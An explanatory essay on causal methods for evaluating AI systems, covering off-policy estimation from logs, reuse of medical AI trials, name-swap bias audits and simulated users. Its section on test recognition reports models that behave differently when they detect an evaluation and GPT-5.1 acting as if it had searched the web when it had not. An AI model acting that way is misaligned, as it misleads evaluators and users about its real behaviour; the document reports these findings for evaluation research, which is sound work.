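The estimate is right on average only if the probabilities are correct and nothing else that affects clicks influenced the old rule's choice. Bottou and colleagues use data from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, to show how a log can mislead when choices weren't random. They compared 2,000 result pages whose top ad had a high predicted click rate with 2,000 whose top ad had a low one. The second ad got clicks 7.5% of the time in the first group and 6.2% in the second, which could suggest that a popular top ad helps the one below it. But the difference reversed when pages were separated by the second ad's own predicted click rate. The figures were 4.8% and 5.1% where that rate was low, and 15.6% and 18.1% where it was high. This is probably because people who search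 for something to buy click more on every ad, and their searches also bring up popular top ads.

Splitting the data helps only with recorded causes. If a doctor chose a treatment because of a condition missing from the records, even unlimited data may not reveal the treatment's effect (Taufiq, 2024, *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*). This problem does not arise when a system chooses at random with known probabilities.

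### Why overlap matters

The method also needs overlap, which means that every action the new system would take was sometimes taken in similar cases in the data. A little overlap is almost as bad as none. The table uses the same 10,000 visits and two click rates but varies how often the old rule showed B. The standard error is the typical size of the estimate's random error.

| B's share of the log | Weight of a click on B | Standard error |
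|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 0.4 points |
| 10% | 9 | 0.8 points |
| 1% | 90 | 2.5 points |
| 0.1% | 900 | 8.0 points |

In the last row, B appears about ten times, and each click on it adds 9 percentage points to the estimate, which is about 0.5% with no clicks, 9.5% with one and 18.5% with two. Even in the original example, the weights are so uneven that the 10,000 records are worth only about 1,200 equally weighted ones by the usual measure, called the effective sample size. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) reports the same problem in education, where the effective sample size fell and different estimators disagreed when a new teaching policy differed greatly from the old one.

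Bottou and colleagues handle extreme weights by dropping records whose weights exceed a limit, then calculating the most the dropped part could contribute. In the last row of the table, dropping B leaves an estimate of 0.5%, but B accounts for 90% of what the new rule would show, so the true click rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 90.5%. This range is too wide to help choose a rule, but it shows that the data must be collected differently. More data of the same kind would reduce ordinary sampling error but would not narrow the range.

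The researchers tested the method on Bing's reserves, the minimum scores ads need to appear above the search results. For five weeks, the system multiplied the reserves on each page by a random number that averaged 1 and usually lay between 0.52 and 1.74. Using data from 22 million pages, the researchers estimated how the numbers of ads and clicks and the revenue would have changed if the reserves had been 18% lower. The estimates closely matched the results on a separate slice of traffic where they lowered the reserves by about that much. The randomisation slightly increased the number of ads above the results but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue. The same log could also be used to estimate the effects of changes that nobody had planned to study, such as setting different reserves for different searches.

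How a company randomises makes a large difference. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, simulated a catalogue of 10,000 items and a new rule that picks among the ten best. A log that concentrated on the ten items with the highest estimated appeal gave as accurate an answer from 1,000 records as a uniformly random log gave from 100,000. If the company knows the new rule and the click rates, the best log shows each item in proportion to

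π_new × √(click rate)

In the two-item example, that means showing B about 92% of the time. If the company knows neither, uniform randomisation protects best against the worst case. Showing mostly promising items loses fewer clicks but provides little information about other items that a later rule might choose.

### Adding a model of the outcome

Another approach is to predict the missing outcomes. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) calls this the direct method. It fits a model of the outcome to the log, then averages the model's predictions for the actions the new rule would take. Its estimates vary less than inverse-propensity ones, but any error in the model carries over into the estimate.

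The doubly robust estimate starts from the direct method and uses the weighted records to correct it:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ [predicted outcome under the new rule + weightᵢ × (rᵢ − predicted outcome for aᵢ)]

Suppose a model correctly predicts a 5% click rate for A but predicts 7% for B, when the correct rate is 8%. The direct method gives 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 7% = 6.8%. The log contains 80 clicks on B, while the model predicts 70. Each of the ten extra clicks has a weight of 9, so together they add 90/10,000 = 0.9 percentage points and bring the estimate to 7.7%.

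The estimate is called doubly robust because it is correct on average if either the predictions or the recorded probabilities are right. Suppose the site recorded B's probability as 20% instead of 10%. The inverse-propensity estimate falls to 4.2%. With correct predictions for both items, the doubly robust estimate is still 7.7%, because its correction averages zero. If the prediction for B and its recorded probability are both wrong, the result is 7.25%. Dudík and colleagues show that the bias depends on the product of the two errors, so it is small when either error is small.

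They tested the three methods on nine classification datasets by hiding the outcome of every label except one chosen at random. The direct method had a large bias. The other two had none, because the probability of choosing each label was known. Of those two, the doubly robust method gave estimates that varied less.

How much the noise falls depends on where it comes from. A good model removes the variation it can predict, but not the randomness of the outcome. In the two-item example, even a perfect model would only lower the standard error from 0.80 to 0.77 points, because nearly all the noise comes from whether individual users happen to click. Doubly robust estimation also doesn't make up for poor overlap. As Taufiq notes, it uses the same weights, so its estimates also become erratic when the new rule differs greatly from the old one.

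### Estimating for a later date

All these estimates describe the period the log covers. If click rates change, a correct estimate for last month can be a poor forecast for next month. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, use recurring patterns to make forecasts. For a Saturday, their estimator applies the usual weights to records from past Saturdays, or from whatever season or holiday matches the target date. A model fitted to the whole log then corrects for other changes over time.

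Suppose B's click rate averages 8% overall but is 10% at weekends and 7.2% on weekdays, while A's is always 5%. The new rule's estimated click rate for a weekend is then 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.5%, instead of the 7.7% calculated from B's overall average. In experiments with synthetic and real recommendation data, the method was substantially more accurate than estimators that ignore time.

Some bias remains if this Saturday differs from earlier ones in a way the model doesn't predict. The log must also contain dates that match the target, so the method suits weekly and seasonal cycles but not changes that have never happened before, such as users' response to a new kind of recommendation.

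### Reusing a trial when models agree

Medical AI systems rarely act at random. A sepsis model with a fixed alert threshold raises an alert for all patients who score above it and no others. Randomising individual alerts would create overlap, meaning similar patients with and without alerts, but it would also undermine doctors' trust. Trials usually randomise hospitals or doctors instead, so their data include no alerts for patients who scored below the tested model's threshold.

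An old trial can be informative about patients for whom the old and new models agree. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called BRIDGE that reuses the data of patients whom both models consider high-risk. The new trial then recruits mainly patients whom only the new model flags. An earlier model from the same team had also flagged 46.6% of the mammograms that one breast cancer model rated in the riskiest 5%, but an older model trained to predict breast density instead of cancer had flagged only 2.5% of them. The overlap between two sepsis models was 64.8%. In simulated screening trials, the design reduced enrolment by 46.6% and saved over $2.8 million.

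Nercessian and colleagues give a checklist of what must stay the same between trials, including the patients, the disease rates, the definition of the outcome, the care that follows an alert and how often doctors comply. The design also assumes that patients with the same prediction get the same care whichever model made it. If doctors trust the new model more than the old one, that assumption fails even when the models agree about a patient.

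### How trust enters the causal graph

In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) include trust in a causal graph, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may affect the second. Random assignment determines which model a hospital gets. The model and the patient's characteristics determine the output, such as an alert, and both the output and those characteristics affect survival. The model can also affect survival through its overall performance. Because of alert fatigue, the same alert for the same patient can have a different result depending on how many false alarms the model has raised.

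The quantity to estimate is the average outcome if hospitals used a new model that was not in the trial. Chen and Oberst do not calculate a single figure for it. They derive a lower and an upper bound from three assumptions:

- Performance monotonicity: for a given patient and output, a better-performing model never leads to a worse outcome.
- Neutral actions: one output, such as "no alert", has the same result whichever model produces it, and the same result as having no model. This makes the trial's control group usable.
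- Bounded outcomes: the outcome has a known minimum and maximum. For survival, these are 0 and 1.

Their main example is a change in the alert threshold. Suppose a trial compared using no model with using a model that alerts for high-risk and very-high-risk patients, and found these survival rates (the numbers are invented).

| Risk | Share of patients | Survival without alert | Survival with alert |
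|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 95% | No data |
| Moderate | 20% | 85% | No data |
| High | 10% | 70% | 80% |
| Very high | 10% | 50% | 65% |

Overall survival was 86% without the model and 88.5% with it. The hospital could raise the threshold so that only very-high-risk patients trigger alerts, increasing precision, the share of alerts that are correct. The control group shows how the other patients do without alerts. Because the alerts would be more trustworthy, monotonicity implies that at least 65% of very-high-risk patients would survive. Overall survival would therefore be at least 87.5%, and it would reach 91% if all very-high-risk patients survived. The new threshold is better than having no model, but the trial can't show whether it is better than the old one.

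Lowering the threshold creates alerts for moderate-risk patients. The trial has no data on how these patients fare after an alert, so their survival could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Even if precision stayed the same, overall survival could be anywhere from 71.5% to 91.5%. If precision fell, as it often does when a model raises more alerts, monotonicity would no longer give a minimum for the other two groups, and the lower bound would drop to 57%. Chen and Oberst prove that nobody can narrow such bounds without further assumptions.

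### Checking the assumptions and choosing a model

A trial of at least two models that differ in performance can show that some of these assumptions are false. Monotonicity is false if patients for whom both models give the same output do worse under the better-performing model. To test neutral actions, researchers compare outcomes under the two models for patients who get no alert from either, or compare patients with no alert from one model to similar patients in the control group. A difference beyond chance contradicts the assumption. This could happen if doctors took the lack of an alert from a trusted model as a sign that the patient was safe.

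Passing the tests does not prove that the assumptions hold, for two reasons given in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026). The assumptions may hold for the models in the trial but not for later ones. The tests also compare averages, so they cannot confirm assumptions about every individual patient.

Chen and Oberst also simulated a case in which the more accurate of two new models leads to worse outcomes. Four equally common types of patient have disease risks of 90%, 70%, 60% and 50%. An alert barely helps the first type, perhaps because doctors are already watching such obvious cases, but it raises survival in the other three by at least 50 percentage points. One new model alerts for the first two types and the other for the last three. The table shows results calculated from the simulation's formulas,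 without sampling error.

| New model alerts for | Accuracy | True survival | Bounds from the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two types | 62.5% | 48% | 36% to 63% |
| Last three types | 47.5% | 71% | 70% to 83% |

A developer who compared accuracy would choose the wrong model. The bounds do not overlap, so a hospital could pick the better model without a new trial. This worked because the simulated trial included two models that, between them, alerted for the last three types.

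For this reason, Chen and Oberst recommend testing several models at once, with different outputs for different patients and a range of reasonable performance. A trial comparing a group in which every patient triggers an alert with one in which none does would produce data on both outputs for every type of patient, but it would show little about the effect of an alert from a credible system, because doctors would soon ignore a system that always raises one.

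### When doctors trust a wrong prediction

Performance monotonicity is the weakest of the assumptions. Zhang and colleagues point out that trust helps only when the prediction is right. Doctors are more likely to follow a mistaken prediction if the model is usually accurate, and the patient may then do worse than with a model nobody trusted. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that better performance improves outcomes after correct predictions and worsens them after incorrect ones. They also assume "counterfactual correctness", meaning that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one would have.

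This makes it possible to set limits on patients' outcomes under alerts that no tested model raised. If a moderate-risk patient had the disease, a new alert would have been correct, so the patient's outcome without an alert is a lower limit on the outcome with one. It is an upper limit if the patient didn't have the disease, because the alert would have been wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation based on data about bail decisions, with outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1. Lowering the threshold increased the share of defendants with alerts from 28% to 80%. Chen and Oberst's method gave bounds 0.70 apart, while the new method gave bounds of 0.43 and 0.76, which are 0.33 apart and contain the true value of 0.73. For a retrained model, the new method narrowed the gap from 0.36 to 0.12. A range of 0.33 is still too wide for choosing between most pairs of model versions, because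 they are likely to differ by much less.

To calculate the narrower bounds, researchers must know the correct prediction for everyone in the trial, and the model's prediction must not affect which prediction turns out to be correct. A radiology tool can meet the second condition because its prediction doesn't change whether a scan shows pneumonia. A model that predicts readmission or death usually can't, because its predictions affect those outcomes. Counterfactual correctness can also fail, for example if a correct diagnosis of a harmless tumour leads to needless surgery.

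### When passive data cannot validate a model

All these methods rely on deliberate randomisation. Many large datasets instead record what people happened to do, such as which films they chose to rate. *No Free Delivery Service* (Nickel, 2024) proves that in some social settings no test on such data can show how good a model is. The proof also covers estimators that reweight the data.

Picture a table with a row for each user, a column for each film and a rating in a small share of the cells. A recommender has to predict the rest. How hard this is depends on the table's rank, which is roughly the number of separate traits needed to describe a user's taste. If taste has two dimensions, say a liking for comedy and a liking for action, one rating can't determine both. With rank k, each user and each film needs at least k ratings, and these must come from films and users that are themselves well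 enough connected. The result applies under four conditions:

- The data come from a different distribution than the one of interest. People rate films that they chose or that a system recommended, while the evaluator wants the average error over all pairs of users and films.
- The ratings are heavy-tailed, so a few popular films and active users account for most of them.
- The rank of the table is higher than the number of connections that the least connected users and films have.
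- The evaluator assumes nothing about people's tastes except a limit on the rank, and treats every complete table that fits the known ratings as equally likely.

A test score then has zero probability of coming within any fixed distance of the true error. Heavy tails make the third condition common. With figures matching a well-known dataset of book ratings, at most 59% of users have enough ratings for a valid test if the rank is 10, and at most 11% if it is 20.

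Nickel also illustrated the problem by constructing 100 complete tables of rank 50 for MovieLens, a standard set of film ratings. All of them fitted the known ratings almost perfectly, but on the missing ratings any two typically differed by 23% to 49% of the full range, depending on the pair. The problem also affects some groups more than others, since at rank 60 a test would be valid for 67% of the technicians in the data but only 14% of the homemakers.

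The fourth condition is the most open to dispute. The probability is exactly zero only if the missing entries can take any value, but real ratings have a minimum and a maximum, which limits how wrong a test can be. Real tastes are also probably more regular than a table picked at random from all those that fit the known entries. An evaluator who assumes more regularity can get a valid test. Nickel replies that this assumption needs independent support, because justifying it with the same data would be circular.

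Collecting more passive data helps little, because most new ratings go to films that already have many. Researchers could instead collect ratings actively, by drawing pairs of users and films at random and obtaining the rating for each pair. An ordinary test would then be valid without any assumption about taste. 10,000 random pairs would be enough to estimate one fixed model's share of wrong predictions to within about one percentage point, however large the catalogue is. But people would have to watch films they would never have chosen, and Nickel considers controlled collection too costly for the huge domains of modern AI. A cheaper option is to seek out the ratings that would best connect poorly covered users and films, perhaps by involving those users in building the dataset.

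Nickel's result is consistent with the success at Bing. Bottou and colleagues studied a moderate change to one setting that they had randomised themselves, and they estimated an average over the searches people were already making. Nickel's result concerns predictions for every possible pair, most of which do not appear in the data.

### The old environment's response

Even a well-randomised log records how people reacted to the system in use at the time. Bottou and colleagues state this limit when they ask what a change would have done "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". Showing more ads might raise revenue on each page while leading users to ignore ads or switch to another search engine. The check on live traffic could not have revealed these reactions, because Bing assigned the different reserves to individual pages rather than users, so no user saw the lower reserves consistently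 enough to adapt to them.

For small changes to an ad system, Bottou and colleagues suggest estimating one part of the response, which is how advertisers will adjust their bids. Advertisers choose their bids according to the clicks they get and the prices they pay. By slightly randomising the ad scores, the company can estimate how each advertiser's clicks and costs would change with its bid. It can then work out what a click is worth to each advertiser and calculate how bids would shift after a small change. The method assumes that advertisers know their results well and bid in their own best interest. It also requires the company to make changes gradually enough for bids to settle, so it offers little help with a completely new system.

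Chen and Oberst's graph includes only one response, doctors' trust, and represents it as a single number. The graph has no path by which a model could change which patients come to the hospital or how the hospital staffs its wards. Douglas and colleagues likewise assume a stable mix of visits and no interference between users, and they say the second assumption may fail on social platforms.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, show that a test can rank a large set of systems almost perfectly and still be wrong about every update a developer proposes. For example, a test that puts only two neighbouring versions out of a thousand in the wrong order has excellent overall accuracy, but a developer who keeps proposing to replace one of those two with the other gets the wrong answer every time. They also simulated Leduc, a simplified form of poker, with opponents who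 adapt. Among updates that looked like improvements beforehand, 2.5% made results worse after the opponents had adapted for one step, and 51.7% did after eight. The opponents were simulated, so these rates don't carry over to other settings, but a log that ended before they adapted would have contained no sign of the reversal.

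## What can changed inputs and simulated environments reveal?

A log contains only responses to the old system, but an evaluator with access to the new system can create new cases for it. A counterfactual test reruns a system on the same case with one feature changed and compares the outputs. A simulation puts the system in an artificial environment, which can respond to what the system does.

### Changing one feature of a case

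Write f(x, a) for the output of a model f on a case with attribute a and other content x. Changing the attribute to a′ has the effect

f(x, a′) − f(x, a)

An evaluator can run a frozen model on an input and on an edited version of it, and see both outputs. If nothing else differs between the runs, the difference between the outputs is the causal effect of the edit.

Changing a model's input shows the effect on its output rather than on people's outcomes. Suppose a screening model recommends a CV under one name and rejects the same CV under another. Whether the applicant gets the job also depends on whether the recruiter follows the recommendation, who else applies and how many jobs there are. The result applies only to the version of the model that was tested, and retraining can change it.

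Some edits to an input should change the model's output. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines a contrast set as a sample of cases very close to an original case, each with its own correct answer. For film reviews, a pair might be "hardly a dull moment" and "hardly a bright moment". A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it gets every case in the set right. A model that calls every review positive scores 50% on such pairs but is consistent on none of them.

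Other edits, such as changing the name on a CV, should usually not affect the system's output. Evaluators test these with paired prompts that are identical except for the name or attribute.

### The GPT-4 prime-number dispute

A 2023 dispute shows how much a test's result depends on which cases it includes. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4, changing only the model. One task was to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 got 97.6% right in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Some headline writers asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

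All 500 numbers in the test were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that this made a change in the model's default answer look like a lost ability. They tried 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version nearly always called them prime, and the June version nearly always called them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were mostly guessing.

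A revised version of the paper added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy now fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June figure is about what a default answer would produce. That version called 98.7% of the numbers composite, and calling all of them composite would score 50%. (The paper prints the total as 99.7%, but its two parts, 49.9% and 48.8%, add up to 98.7%.)

A shortcut would explain the March figure as well as real ability would. Chen and colleagues drew their composite numbers from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A model that called only those numbers composite would get all the primes and 67% of the composites right, or 84% overall. The March version did recognise multiples of 2 and 5, which Narayanan and Kapoor had left out of their test. The match with the March figure may be a coincidence, but it makes 84% accuracy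 weak evidence of an ability to test for primes.

GPT-4 still got worse for anyone who relied on that prompt, which asked it to reason step by step. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. The change also affected a task without yes-or-no answers, in which Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 how many "happy" numbers lay in a short range. These numbers are defined by repeatedly summing the squares of their digits. Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and the June version again answered without working through the steps.

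Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from behaviour. A different prompt may still bring out the old ability, but a product built around the old prompt can stop working. A contrast set would have exposed the default answers from the start. If each prime had been paired with a composite, the June version could have classified both numbers correctly in at most 2.4% of the pairs, because it got only 2.4% of the primes right.

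### Swapping names on CVs

Many paired-prompt studies of language models look for discrimination. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of fictitious candidates for 6,006 real US job postings. The candidates in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The models saw one candidate at a time and answered yes or no on whether to offer the candidate a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

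GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered yes for applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than for those with Black names (95% interval 1.82 to 2.43). A large field experiment with human recruiters had found a gap of 1.6 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Seven of those nine results remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in fine-tuning explain the reversal, but they did not test this, and they included only one model from the earlier generation.

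A small average gap can hide many changed decisions. With Llama-3.1-8B, the two candidates got different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%), but most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of only 3 points.

Some of the differences may not be caused by the names, since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero and treated the answers as deterministic. But Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) warn in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers. Evaluators therefore need to rerun the unchanged prompts too, because if that alters 5% of the answers, a name swap that also alters 5% is no evidence of an effect.

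Random changes should favour each group about equally often, so a one-sided pattern is still informative. With GPT-3.5-turbo, only the White candidate got a yes in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. McNemar's test compares the two counts:

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

This is far above the 5% threshold of 3.84, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The result also held when Gao and colleagues accounted for each job posting supplying four pairs.

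Even when groups don't really differ, the expected gap between the highest and lowest group averages grows with the number of groups compared. With four equally large groups, it is about 1.8 times what it is with two. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of bias in AI decisions, warns that evaluators who ignore this can mistake noise for bias. Only four of its 34 reported results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

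### When the format matters as much as the name

Vohra and Ravikiran took profiles from AgentFairBench for hiring, lending and medical triage, and added names that signal race and gender. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models. Each request asked a model to rate a profile from 1 to 5, make a yes-or-no decision or rank four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, with an interval that included zero.

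Such a result means little unless the test could have detected a bias. To check, Vohra and Ravikiran planted known biases in the triage rankings. They estimated a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08. The interval for the smaller difference included zero, so the test could miss a small bias.

The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their names. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places in the ranking. In standard deviations, this was about twice the largest effect of race on the same outcome, but the difference between the two effects was not significant.

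One of the study's own checks also went wrong at first because it compared Black and White candidates with different applications. New wording for the instructions seemed to produce a gap of 0.32 between the two groups, but the gap shrank to 0.01 when Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications. A paired test works only if the pairs stay intact in every subset of the data.

The two hiring studies used different profiles, different prompts and mostly different models, so their results can both be right. But an evaluator can't assume that a gap found in one audit will appear in another.

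### What else changes with the name

A name conveys more than race. AgentFairBench notes that a Hispanic name may also suggest where a person was born. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence from nine models that the prose of anonymised CVs still reveals demographic identity. After a name swap, the name and the prose may therefore suggest different identities.

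In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four ways to signal race: a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation and an explicit description. They used 14.8 million prompts for medical, salary or legal advice. For each cue, they measured how the answers differed from answers to a prompt with no cue.

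The shifts for Black and White users had a correlation of 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, but shifts for the same group had a correlation of only 0.66 when the type of cue differed. So how a prompt signalled race affected the answers more than which race it signalled. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues suggested an advantage for Black users and others a disadvantage. A study that uses only names can't reveal this, so Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues.

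Edits can also create unrealistic cases. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, object that inserting a group label into a CV breaks the label's normal relationship with education, experience and address. They generated about 60,800 CVs from US population statistics, which allowed them to split the effect of group membership on a model's score:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through name and address

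The distinction matters in US law, which may permit a disparity that comes from job-related qualifications but not one that comes from stand-ins for race. A name swap measures only part of the last term.

Greater realism required new assumptions. Yu and colleagues assume that first names depend only on gender and age, and surnames only on race. First names in their data therefore carry no extra information about race, although many name-swap studies rely on first names to indicate race.

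How realistic an edit must be depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Even an unusual CV can show that a model reacts to names. To learn how much that reaction matters in use, an evaluator needs a realistic mix of CVs and a realistic decision. AgentFairBench's triage test lacked a realistic decision. It used a yes-or-no choice, and a clinician objected that this implied rejecting patients, whereas triage sets priorities among them.

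### Can race or sex change alone?

A deeper objection is that nobody can change a person's race or sex and hold everything else fixed. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) argues that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. If so, sex is not a separate cause of them that a test could vary on its own.

In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) replies that an audit with fictitious CVs changes a signal of race, not race itself, and that this can reveal discrimination even if race is a social construct. The reply works well for language models, which receive only the signals in the text.

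Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that calling an action discriminatory is partly judging it wrong, and that a counterfactual difference alone cannot justify that judgement. An evaluator can accept this and still use the test to show that the name changed the output, but whether the change is unjust is a moral and legal question.

### Tests under simulated shifts

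In a simulation, unlike in a paired-prompt test, each output can affect what happens next. This lets an evaluator estimate R(new, D_new), the new model's error on the data it will produce, before deploying it. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the simulated response matches the real one.

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, often uses simulated environments. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) identifies five things that can change: the starting situation, how the agent observes its surroundings, how its policy is implemented, how the surroundings respond to its actions, and how it is rewarded.

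They trained three standard algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, to reach a goal on a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles. After 250 of the 400 episodes, they changed one of the five components and continued training. The table shows the success rate at the end, averaged over five runs.

| Change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The obstacles start to move | 91% | 44% | 40% |
| The agent's view shifts by one square | 61% | 65% | 90% |
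| The agent starts from another side | 48% | 81% | 62% |
| The rewards change | 68% | 61% | 62% |
| The agent's action scores are rounded | 77% | 78% | 83% |

No algorithm was best under every change. Results varied widely between runs, so the small differences mean little, but DQN was far ahead when the obstacles moved and last when the view shifted. The size of a change matters too. In an existing robot-hand benchmark, a method called PIE-G lost about 17% of its performance after a small change in camera angle and 81% after a larger one. Anyone who calls a system robust should therefore specify which changes it faced and how large they were.

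In the grid experiment, the researchers imposed each change themselves, so the results show how well an algorithm recovers from an outside change but not what happens when its own behaviour causes one. Testing that would require a simulation that reacts to the algorithm, such as one in which spammers rewrite their messages once a filter starts to block them.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. They prove this by reconstructing the causal model from how the agent's decisions change from one shift to another. Success under a few tested shifts is much weaker evidence that a system will handle new ones, because different causal models can lead to the same decisions in those few cases. The theorem assumes that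 the agent's decisions do not affect the environment, so it does not cover performativity.

### Simulated users

For a chatbot or a recommender, the environment is mostly people. Developers can simulate these users with a language model, which is much cheaper than recruiting people, but the simulated users may not respond as real ones would.

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models answered questions about affordable housing as residents with different profiles. The effect of distance on Qwen's simulated responses depended heavily on which details the prompt included. When the profile gave a political party but not whether the person owned a home, Qwen's support for the housing fell by 0.20 if it was nearby. When the profile gave both details, support fell by only 0.03. Distance had no effect when the profile gave only home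 ownership status or neither detail.

Missing answers were another problem. The model Mistral completed only 171 of 720 sessions, and the incomplete sessions were unevenly spread across identity groups. Leaving them out would have changed the population the study was meant to represent.

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) suggests that a profile with an explicit description, such as "a Hispanic woman", may trigger stereotypes more readily than one with a name, such as "Ms. Hernandez".

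Simulated users are still useful for finding faults. If a system gives dangerous advice to a simulated user, the fault is real. Simulated users are less reliable for estimating how often a fault will occur or how people will adapt after months of use.

### How to prove a simulator wrong

A mismatch between a simulator's predictions and past data doesn't always mean that the simulator is wrong. Suppose a digital twin, a simulator of a real system such as a patient, predicts that 55% of patients would survive if they all received a certain drug. In the hospital's records, 60% of patients received the drug and 70% of those survived. The twin may be right, because doctors may have given the drug to healthier patients.

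Taufiq develops causal bounds that hold even if the records omit the doctors' reasons. A simple version for a single treatment shows the idea. If everyone had received the drug, the patients who did receive it would have had the same outcomes, so they contribute 0.6 × 70% = 42 percentage points of survival. Nobody knows how the other 40% of patients would have done. Either none or all of them might have survived, so

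42% ≤ survival if everyone receives the drug ≤ 82%

If we ignore sampling error, a twin that predicts 90% must be wrong, whatever the doctors' reasons were. Predictions of 55% and 75% both pass, although at most one can be right. Taufiq extends the method to sequences of treatments and applies it to the Pulse Physiology Engine, a simulator of the human body.

Past data can therefore show that a simulator is wrong, but a simulator that matches the data may still be wrong, for example because two errors cancel out. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left 70% of the time and has an accurate camera. If the agent instead starts on the left 30% of the time and the camera image is mirrored, the camera still shows "left" 70% of the time. The two cases produce the same camera record until the agent moves.

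Past data also contain no responses to actions nobody has taken, such as trades based on a new forecast in Schmitt's example. To check a simulated response, an evaluator needs a real one to compare it with, perhaps from a small randomised rollout.

### When a model recognises the test

Even a good simulation can mislead if the model detects that it is being evaluated (test recognition) and behaves differently as a result. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for test recognition by showing each model a request it had received earlier and asking what the request was for. When the candidates were identical apart from their names, the models, given no suggested answers, described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time.

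The models also ranked these identical candidates equally every time. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and they described those requests as bias tests just as often. The study therefore can't show whether the models gave equal rankings because they recognised a test and behaved well for the evaluator, or because the applications were the same.

It is also hard to measure whether models recognize a test. Vohra and Ravikiran disguised some of the tests by varying the candidates' qualifications as well as their names. Given a list of possible purposes, the models identified 70% of the disguised tests as fairness tests, but they gave the same answer for 74% of similar requests that contained no racial contrast. When the models answered in their own words, they mentioned fairness or bias only 2% of the time, so the list had apparently suggested the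 answer.

If recognition changes behaviour, it can invalidate a carefully designed counterfactual test. The evaluator measures

f(x, a′, test) − f(x, a, test)

but the difference that matters to users is

f(x, a′, real use) − f(x, a, real use)

A model might treat two names equally in the first case but not in the second, and more test cases of the same kind would not reveal this.

To find out whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior, researchers have to vary that recognition while keeping the task the same. Anthropic tried this in its safety evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025. The model sometimes remarked that a scenario looked like a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

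Developers can also replay real usage data, which gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. They take past conversations, remove personal details, delete the old model's last reply and have the new model write a replacement. If they also rerun the old model, they get a paired comparison on requests that people actually make. In December 2025, OpenAI described tests of this kind, which revealed that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information.

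A replay normally stops after one reply, because the user's next message in the log responds to the old model. A simulated user could continue the conversation, but this has the weaknesses described above. Agents that send emails or edit files need simulated tools, and flaws in those tools can show the agent that it is being tested. Finding rare faults also requires a very large sample. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 100,000, a replay of 100,000 conversations has a 63% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires about 300,000.

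## What should be monitored once a system affects its own results?

Tests before deployment miss some faults, and others develop later, so someone has to keep monitoring a system in use. But once people act on the system's predictions, comparing those predictions with what happens can make a good model look bad or hide the decline of a failing one.

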